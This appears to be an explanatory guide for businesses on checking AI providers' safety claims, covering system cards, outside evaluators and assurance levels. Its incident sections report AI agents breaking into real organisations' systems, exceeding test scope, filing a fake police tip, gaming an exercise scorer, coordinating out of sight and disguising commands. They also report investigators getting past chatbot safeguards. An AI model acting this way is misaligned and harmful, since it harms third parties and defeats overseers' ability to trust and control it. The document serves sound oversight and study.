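# Checking AI Providers' Safety Claims: What Businesses Can Verify, What Expertise to Keep, and When to Stop or Switch

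## What a business can and cannot see of the AI it uses

Most organisations that use artificial intelligence did not build it. A bank or an insurer typically buys software that sends the firm's data to a large language model (a program that has learned to read and write from a huge body of text), which runs on computers the firm does not control. The provider is the company that develops the model and supplies it to others. The deploying business is the organisation that uses the model in its own work and is responsible for the results. Providers make safety claims, which are statements that a model or system will not cause a particular harm, or that a particular safeguard exists and works. The deploying business has to decide how far to rely on these claims, usually without seeing the model's inner workings.

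A business can verify how a system behaves on its own cases, because it has the cases and can judge the answers. It can partly verify which model it is getting. Without help from someone with more access or more data, it cannot verify how the provider trained the model, whether the provider's internal safeguards work as described, or how often very rare failures happen.

In practice, many businesses check less than they could. The best recent figures come from British finance, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems in the survey and 53% of those that firms rated highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A Chinese news report on the survey, 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权*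 (2026), says that only 24% of firms claimed to understand these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The sample is small, with 105 firms completing the full questionnaire, and the answers were self-reported. But regulators watch finance more closely than most industries, so other sectors probably don't do much better.

### An insurer and its messages

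A hypothetical insurer receives 2,000 customer messages a day and uses a hosted model to sort them into urgent and routine. About 100 are urgent, such as reports of a burst pipe or a driver stranded after a crash. The serious error is marking an urgent message as routine, because it then waits in a queue with about 1,900 others. Marking a routine message as urgent wastes a minute or two of a clerk's time.

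Overall accuracy says little here. A system that marked every message routine would be right 95% of the time and would miss every emergency.

### Who sees what along the supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) trace the organisations behind AI products, from chip makers and cloud companies through model providers and application builders to the enterprises that use the products. They identified about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents, but warn that private deals are missing. A customer trying to trace its own supply chain from the outside would also miss such deals.

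The insurer's chain has three main links: the provider, a software vendor and the insurer itself. The provider knows what went into training, what its own tests showed and which safeguards run behind the service. The vendor chose which model to call, wrote the instructions that define what counts as urgent, and perhaps added its own filters, but it knows little more about the model's training than any other customer. The insurer sees the messages and the labels that come back. Some days later, it also learns what happened to the customer, such as whether a reported damp patch turned out to be a burst pipe, which nobody else in the chain knows.

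Real chains are often longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes intermediaries that process data, adjust models or monitor them for others. Each intermediary adds a step that the business at the end of the chain cannot inspect.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of risks often does not pass down the supply chain with the product. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. Some do not realise that they have created a risk. And some risks arise only when one supplier's technology is combined with another's, so nobody can see them until the customer switches the system on. The third reason matters most for a deploying business, because even a candid provider could not warn it about a problem that did not exist until the vendor's software began handling the insurer's messages.

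### The model and the system

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained network, and the instructions, data, tools, filters and people around it. Providers mostly test the model, but businesses use the whole system.

Suppose the provider truthfully reports that its model recognises urgent messages very well, but the vendor's software cuts each message to its first 300 words to save money. A customer writes the insurer four paragraphs about a disputed premium and mentions at the end that water is coming through the ceiling. The model never receives the last paragraph, so the system marks the message routine, even though the provider's claim is true.

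Researchers have found this gap in several kinds of product. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents (systems that take actions as well as producing text), tests the model together with the control layer around it and the environment it works in. With a different control layer, the same model can behave differently and so carry different risks. *Beyond Her* (2026) looks at companion apps, where the platform instructs the model to play a character, and notes that providers' published safety tests rarely examine how safety varies with those instructions. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns that benchmarks that reach a model only through its API (the interface that other software calls) and look narrowly at accuracy don't measure how consistently the finished product answers or whether its safety mechanisms hold.

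*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found that only four came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. Nearly all 30 rely on three families of models. Even specialists can struggle to tell what a safety claim covers. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers of a safety argument published by Google DeepMind could not establish whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails.

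Some protections seem to belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues this in reply to the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose slogan was that AI safety is not a model property. A model that resists manipulation is a better starting point for any system, so a business choosing between two models should care which one resists better. The provider's result is a reason to shortlist a model, but the insurer cannot use it to work out how many urgent messages its own system will miss.

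The model may also change over time. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that engineers normally certify a fixed configuration, but a provider can update a hosted model without giving the system's owner any say.

### Which model is answering

A business that pays for a named model can reasonably ask whether that model is the one replying. The doubt is greatest with resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell indirect access to well-known models, to check whether they serve the models they advertise.

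Outsiders can detect many model substitutions. *KBF* (2026) identifies a model by the limits of its knowledge, putting the same harmless questions to a suspect service and to the provider's official one. Across 16 commercial services from eight model families, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have made economic sense for a dishonest service, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself.

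The result is impressive, but the method needs a trustworthy official service to compare against. It can therefore expose a dishonest reseller, but it is much less useful when the doubt is about the provider. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) adds that similar models behave so much alike that checks on outputs alone often fail against realistic substitution strategies. The insurer would also need the vendor to give it direct access to the model, because it receives only "urgent" or "routine", which leaves almost nothing to fingerprint.

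Proof of which model version is running would be better than fingerprints. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on verification co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes such proof as technically tractable and commercially useful. Some chips can already attest that they have loaded the expected model and that nobody has altered the code. But this technology is currently impractical for most of the largest models, and the customer still has to trust the chip's maker. For now, a business can only partly verify which model it is using.

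### Four kinds of safety claim

How far a business can check a claim depends on the kind of claim. The most important distinction comes from Seth and Sankarapu (2026), who argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests can support claims about bias, robustness and the presence of a capability, but not the claim that a model has no hidden objective or does not deceive. This is a position paper and the classification is their own judgement, but it is a useful start. For customers, it is useful to separate four kinds of claim.

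Some claims concern behaviour a business can observe, such as "the system marks messages that report an injury as urgent". The insurer can test this claim without anyone's permission, using its own messages and correct answers supplied by people who know the work.

Other claims are about what happens inside the provider, such as "we did not train on customers' data" or "a second program screens every answer". Checking these requires records or inspection by someone the provider lets in. The insurer may notice signs of a screening program when it blocks something, but cannot tell whether the program screens everything. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on disclosure, found that they disclose least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. Testing from outside is a poor substitute for this access. According to *Understanding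 AI from the Inside* (2026), a tester who finds a phrase that defeats a safeguard learns that the safeguard fails, but not why or which component to repair.

Then there are rates of rare events: "the model produces a dangerous answer fewer than once in 100,000 times." Such a claim needs an enormous number of trials, or pooled records from many customers, under conditions close to real use. The insurer handles about 36,500 urgent messages a year. If the system missed one in 100,000 of them, the insurer would wait nearly three years, on average, for a single case, and could not tell that rate from one twice as good. (How many cases an ordinary test needs is a matter for the section on testing.)

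Running more tests does not solve the problem if the tests differ from actual use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies failures triggered by input features that are rare in testing but common in use. Suppose the insurer draws its test from a pool of messages in which one in 10,000 is a transcribed phone call, and the system gets every transcript wrong. A test of 1,000 messages has about a 90% chance of containing no transcripts. If the insurer then opens a voice line and transcripts rise to 2% of traffic, the system will mishandle 40 messages a day.

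Srivastava proves that even a careful tester faces this limit. For any method of estimating the live risk from the test, there is a model on which the expected error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where ε is the share of triggering inputs in the test population, δ is their share in live use, m is the number of tests, and L is the gap in average loss between triggering inputs and the rest. In the insurer's case, with L equal to 1, this minimum is about nine messages a day. The theorem assumes that the tester never sees live traffic, but the insurer sees it every morning. It can add transcripts to its test in the week the voice line opens, if someone thinks to do so.

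The hardest claims to verify are predictions about future conduct, such as "the model will behave as well in use as it did in our tests" or "it will not pursue aims of its own". Seth and Sankarapu's argument applies fully to these claims. A model that hides a bad property during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it, so no amount of good behaviour can show which kind of model it is. Evidence would have to come partly from inside the model, together with continued monitoring in use. Seth and Sankarapu cite work in which simple detectors, reading a model's internal activity, caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Those detectors need access to the model's internals, which outside verifiers do not routinely get and customers do not get at all.

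Providers rarely keep the four apart. "Safe for customer service" could mean any of them, and the insurer's first job is to ask which.

### The 2020 report and its ten mechanisms

People were asking whether users could check developers' claims before the current generation of models. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) grew out of a workshop in April 2019. Its co-authors came from more than 26 institutions, according to Partnership on AI's *PAI Researchers Co-author Multistakeholder Report on Improving Verifiability in AI Development*. One of the paper's opening questions was whether a hypothetical user who wanted to machine-translate sensitive documents could verify what the developer said about privacy.

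"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" argues that published ethics principles are not enough, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company follows them. It asks developers to make verifiable claims, which it defines as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". This standard is looser than mathematical proof because the evidence need only make a claim more or less likely. The paper proposes ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, and progress on them has been very uneven.

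| Mechanism proposed in 2020 | State in 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Third-party auditing | Partly in use. Government institutes and independent evaluators test some leading models before release, mostly by voluntary agreement. |
| Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) | In routine use at large providers. |
| Bounties for finding bias or safety flaws | In use at some providers, mainly for ways round safeguards. |
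| Sharing of incidents | Partly in use. California's SB-53 law, for one, sets a short deadline for reporting. |
| Audit trails | Partly in use. A business can log its own system's inputs and outputs, but the provider's development records stay with the provider. |
| Interpretability (explaining a model by its internal workings) | A research tool. Seth and Sankarapu judge it too immature to settle the hardest claims alone. |
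| Privacy-preserving machine learning | In limited use. Researchers are developing audits in which neither side reveals its secrets. |
| Secure hardware | Available, but typically impractical for the largest models, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. |
| Precise measurement of computing power | Still research, and providers disclose little about training compute. |
| Computing power for academics | In use through public programmes, on a far smaller scale than the leading companies command. |

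Red teaming has spread furthest, and a provider can do it without giving outsiders access. The customer hears about it afterwards, usually from the system card, the document a provider publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Secure hardware could one day let the insurer confirm for itself which model is processing its messages. The insurer can already apply some of the ten to its own system without seeing inside the model. It can keep an audit trail of the messages that went in and the labels that came back, and it can run a small red team, with claims staff writing awkward messages to see which urgent ones the system misses.

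## How to read a provider's safety document

A business usually finds a provider's safety claims in the system card. A card typically reports what the model can do, which dangerous abilities the provider looked for, how often the model refused harmful requests, how it behaved when given tools, and which safeguards surround it. It can run to more than a hundred pages, and most of them will not concern any one customer. The insurer can skip nearly everything about biological weapons, but it should read closely anything about needless refusals, because an overcautious model might decline to handle a message that describes an assault or an overdose.

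Providers also change their cards after publication. OpenAI (2026) changed its GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September to report, in an appendix, results from updated versions of some of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic (2026) made several corrections to its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 25 June. One corrected the summary, which had put the alignment risk at "low" when the body of the card put it at "very low". In another, Anthropic admitted that it had described a change in grading that its published scores did not yet include. A customer should therefore keep a dated copy of the card and check the summary against the sections it summarizes.

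### Seven questions for each claim

The method is to copy each claim that is relevant to the business's own use, word for word, and ask the same seven questions about it.

1. Which version did the provider test? One name can cover several. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, people using those models in its Codex and ChatGPT Work products stayed on the July versions, which had the same names.
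2. Which safeguards were on? Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are one model in two configurations, so a result for one may not hold for the other.
3. Who ran the test? It could be the provider, a contractor or an outside evaluator. It also helps to know who decided what to publish.
4. What were the tasks? The business needs to know where the cases came from, how closely they resemble its own, and whether the provider counted single replies or whole conversations.
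5. What was the threshold? A pass mark means most when the provider fixed it before seeing the results.
6. What was the result? A percentage needs the number of trials behind it.
7. What result would have changed the decision to release the model?

The most revealing question is whether any score would have delayed the release. If none would have, the test described the model without protecting anyone. The correct entry will often be "not stated", which is still useful because the insurer can turn these gaps into a short list of specific questions for its vendor to pass on to the provider.

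### Three claims taken apart

In a post about GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, OpenAI writes that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Cyber jailbreaks are attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules against helping with hacking. The failure rate on these tests fell from 41% to 8.5%, a nearly fivefold reduction.

But an attacker can try more than once, so their overall chance of success is not 8.5%. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, including programs that screen for abuse, so an attacker's true chance could be much higher or much lower. A customer cannot repeat the test without OpenAI's set of requests, and a customer that wrote its own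 attacks might have its account suspended.

In the safety overview for the same model, OpenAI makes the broader claim that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, some taken from real use and some written by red-teamers. It also claims a "Pareto improvement", meaning that the model handles unsafe requests better without refusing more harmless ones. Using real requests is a strength, since invented ones are often unlike what people type. But OpenAI compares the model only with an older one, so a customer can't tell from the result whether GPT-6 Astra is safe enough.

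The insurer can check half of this claim itself. It can collect a few hundred past messages about assaults, fires and overdoses, run them through its system, and count how many the model declines to handle. It should also find out what the vendor's software does when the model refuses. If the software files unanswered messages as routine, the insurer will miss every urgent message that the model needlessly refuses.

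A risk rating is the hardest claim to use. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from poor alignment as "low", up from "very low", and explains that recent incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. This is candid, since a higher risk rating does not help sell a model. But Anthropic released the models anyway, and a customer cannot tell how high the rating would have to be to prevent a release. The customer also cannot test the rating, because it is a prediction about future conduct.

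| Question | Cyber refusals (GPT-6 Astra) | Unsafe and harmless requests (GPT-6 Astra) | Alignment risk (Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | GPT-6 Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol, with no release date for Sol | The same pair | Both models |
| Safeguards on | Apparently only the model's own refusals | Not stated with the claim | An overall judgement, not one test |
| Tester | OpenAI | OpenAI, using some red-teamers' requests | Anthropic |
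| Tasks | OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks | Difficult requests from real use and red teaming | Evidence of several kinds, including real incidents |
| Threshold | Not stated with the claim | Better than the older model | A word, with no number |
| Result | 91.5% refused, up from 59% | Safer, with no rise in needless refusals | Up from "very low" to "low" |
| Result that would have changed the release | Not stated with the claim | Not stated with the claim | Not stated with the claim |
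| Can a customer repeat it? | No | Yes, for harmless requests | No |

### Where system cards fall short

Providers set thresholds for the most severe risks, but the names can mislead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a model's ability in a field such as cybersecurity can be rated "High" or "Critical". GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cybersecurity, and the company still released it widely, so the rating does not mean that a model can't be sold. OpenAI used its ratings of the August versions of GPT-5.6 to decide which safeguards to apply, and that is probably the best way for a customer to read them. The framework doesn't cover everyday claims, such as a lower rate of needless refusals, so the customer has to decide what rate is acceptable.

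Providers often test a different configuration from the one they sell, which can make the product look worse or better than it is. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these evaluations without the filters and monitoring that protect its public models, to measure what the underlying model can do. A customer who assumed those results described the product would be too pessimistic. The insurer is more likely to be too optimistic, for instance if the vendor's software cuts messages short.

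Selective reporting is hard to prove from outside because readers see only what the provider chose to publish. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a rough idea of how much providers publish. The average developer scored 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, though the index also changed some of its questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. A business can use these scores to guess how many of the seven questions will go unanswered, but not to pick the safer model.

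The provider sells the model, so it also has a commercial interest in how the results look. It chooses most of the tests, grades them and writes the card. This can skew the card even if every statement in it is true. For example, a company might run twenty tests and put only the three most flattering results in its summary.

Even when results are complete and honest, the model may have detected that it was probably being tested and behaved better than it would in ordinary use. Such test awareness makes a good score weaker evidence of live behaviour, and a customer cannot tell how much weaker.

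### Four chatbots tested under cover

One way to judge safety claims is to compare them with how the products behave in tests the provider hasn't been told about. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, did this in spring 2026 with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, made public in November, describes an attempt to get information from each chatbot that would help someone plan an attack.

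GAO chose the four chatbots based on how widely Americans use them. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about the electrical grid. Investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They would stop when a chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

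All four chatbots produced such information, each in under 12 hours. The requests triggered safeguards on every platform, such as refusals, deleted content or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them. GAO then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and judged it viable.

The result is serious but limited. GAO tested each chatbot only once, which is too few tests to calculate a failure rate. It did not publish which chatbot gave which answers, so customers cannot use the results to rank providers. The companies have also changed their products since the spring. Brinsa notes that GAO could not verify every step of the plans and found mistakes in them.

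According to Brinsa, OpenAI responded that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT replies from the tests and judged that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99% of the replies were acceptable, yet GAO still obtained information that it considered usable for an attack. A series of mostly acceptable replies can add up to a harmful result, so it matters whether a provider's system card reports results by reply or by conversation. The insurer's system is much less exposed to this problem than a public chatbot, because it reads each message once and returns a label, so a stranger cannot spend hours trying to manipulate it.

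### Incidents that Anthropic found late

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. On 30 July, it reported finding three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

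The models had been doing exercises that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude extracted passwords and other credentials from a real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it before the site removed it about an hour later.

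The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 24 July, the day after it started looking. At first it could reach only two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

The first search also missed a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic reported on 9 September. It came to light in August while staff were gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. So when Anthropic corrected its June card to rate alignment risk as "very low", at least two of the break-ins had already happened and nobody at the company knew. The rating may have been an honest reading of the evidence Anthropic had, but important evidence was missing.

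Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July, the company wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently taken the real internet for part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A system card mostly reports the results of such checks, so no card can guarantee that a model is free of such misalignment. Anthropic still thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. It also says that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

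These cases also show why a provider should report a percentage with the number of runs behind it and how they were tested. The three July incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, used a single model, and counted a wider range of actions. Both figures are correct, but a provider that quoted only the first would give a much more reassuring impression.

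*Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic also drew different conclusions after both replayed the worst of those runs with newer models. Anthropic found that its newer models began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, compared with 83% for Mythos 5, and doubted that test awareness explained the drop. The institute thought it might, since the newer models mention being tested far more often. Anthropic, which sells the newer models, reached the more favourable conclusion. That conclusion may still be right, but a customer should give more weight to results on which both agree.

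A less severe group of cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

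Claude Haiku 4.5, which was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, used a sensitive Philadelphia police form to submit a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. *Anthropic’s AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that the tip went in on 18 July and that Anthropic found it on 28 September. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026) confirms that the company told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted. A spam filter had caught the tip, so no investigator had seen it.

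The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts and making purchases, but nobody had thought to prohibit submitting forms. A business can overlook an action in the same way. The insurer's current system can only attach a label, so the worst it can do is attach the wrong one. If the vendor later offers a version that replies to customers or opens claims, the insurer will need to reread the card to see how the model behaves when it can take actions.

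### What can be said for the providers

Most of this evidence comes from the companies themselves. Neither of the organisations Anthropic first reached knew about the break-ins, so the company could probably have kept quiet for some time. Instead it published them, corrected its flattering explanation six weeks later, released the transcript of the most worrying case, and agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new program that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. After the October cases, the company also cut off live internet access for its internal tests until it could confirm that its new monitoring worked.

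The credit needs some qualification, because Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and the UK institute published an account of its own incident before Anthropic assessed it. But a business that buys payroll or accounting software rarely gets nearly this much information about how the product fails. Providers also have a reason to be accurate, since they may be sued for overstating their safety.

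Organisations can have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic left most of the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. GAO did not publish its methods for a similar reason. Publishing jailbreaks would help attackers, and if the test questions entered training data, later models could score well simply by having seen them.

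These reasons do not explain every omission. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the October report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts Anthropic reviewed, and the share of runs affected. Anthropic could have published those figures without naming anyone or helping an attacker. The review was still going on, which may explain why they were left out, but a customer can reasonably ask for them once it ends.

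Customers should also avoid penalising providers for disclosing incidents. If the insurer rejects Anthropic because of its published incidents and chooses a provider that has published none, that provider may never have looked for any. A fairer approach is to ask every provider on the shortlist whether it has searched its own test records for unintended actions, how many records it searched, and what it found.

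## What outside evaluators add, and where their assurance stops

An outside evaluator is an organization other than the provider or the customer that tests a model or examines the provider's practices. It may be a government institute, a nonprofit or a company. Outside evaluators can check some claims that customers can't, especially claims about what happens inside the provider. How much they can check depends mostly on what the provider lets them see.

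### Three levels of access

An evaluator with access only to the public product sees what any customer sees. GAO tested four chatbots this way. The evaluator's skill and patience are still useful, since few businesses would let staff spend days trying to break a chatbot. But such a test can't show whether the provider already knew about a weakness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments still rely on public products and public information. These sources rarely reveal the exact conditions of a provider's own tests, or whether the provider softened or withheld bad results.

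Providers give some evaluators special access to models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let the nonprofit METR use their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. An evaluator with this access can find abilities that users of the public product can't see.

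Testing a finished model just before release misses a lot. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst failures may happen while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. The risk also depends on how the company monitors its models and responds to problems, which testing the model alone doesn't show. The results are also less reliable if the model recognizes that it is being tested, because it may then behave differently.

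The deepest access is to internal documents and staff. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. Such access can expose weak reasoning. In its original review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR also found that Anthropic had mistakenly counted one missing survey answer as negative.

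In a later case, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in the private version of the document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was probably accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two.

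### Four levels of assurance

Because "independently audited" could mean any of this, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, meaning those whose systems are at most about a year behind the best.

| Level | What the auditors examine | How much confidence it supports | State in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on what the company provides | Limited, because the findings depend on the company's information being accurate and complete | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
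| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company as well as in one system | Greater, because the auditors rely less on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Higher again, but still short of excluding serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, in enough depth to detect deception by the company | Enough to rule out any deception that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

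Even a good audit today therefore depends on the provider being broadly honest. That is probably a fair assumption for most purposes, since a company caught lying to its auditors would lose a great deal, but a business should still record it as an assumption.

### What METR found at OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in is the best example of what access lets outside evaluators find. People had believed that one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number at roughly 700.

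OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some of the exercises were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software through the same internal repository, and some found they could leave messages for one another there. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July.

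Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the exercises. But they assumed the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check. Hundreds of agents then worked on ways to fool the check they expected, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked.

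No customer could have discovered this. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

The three investigators needed time as well as access. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice, for six days in all, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together and what was missing. If they had stopped after two days, they would have published a mistake. Until the third visit, they thought the word "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had sent hundreds of assignments to others.

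OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered. The scope left out a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the company's plans for preventing a repeat, which are probably the two things a customer would most want to know about. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised some of the commands it ran. The disguises were small in scale, but an evaluator who reads a provider's logs now has to consider whether the model has altered them, even when the provider is honest.

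### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) puts the team at six people. They have company equipment and a workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

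METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic decides what evidence to redact. Anthropic says it keeps some information private because it could help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

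METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers got the conclusions and a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

A House of Commons committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic has a serious reason for withholding the missing details, which could help other developers go faster. But an insurer is unlikely to get a private copy if a parliamentary committee has to argue for one.

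### OpenAI's narrower pilot

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise on 12 September, but what followed was more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company to examine whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. They will work under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception.

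NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot does not meet the September pledge.

Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which has already proved useful. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent a definite finding. If Apollo later reports that it found no attempts at subversion, readers will at least know how thoroughly it could look.

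### Whether the evaluators are independent enough

METR does not take payment from companies for independent assessments like the one at OpenAI. *Updates* records funding commitments to METR of around $71 million over six months, so METR doesn't need their fees. But it does accept free use of their models, including about $400,000 worth from OpenAI in the Hugging Face investigation.

A provider's goodwill may matter more to an evaluator than its money. An evaluator that embarrasses a provider may not be invited back, and other providers will notice. METR admits that it felt pressure not to discourage companies from calling in outsiders after an incident, and that this affected its judgement while drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stands by its conclusions.

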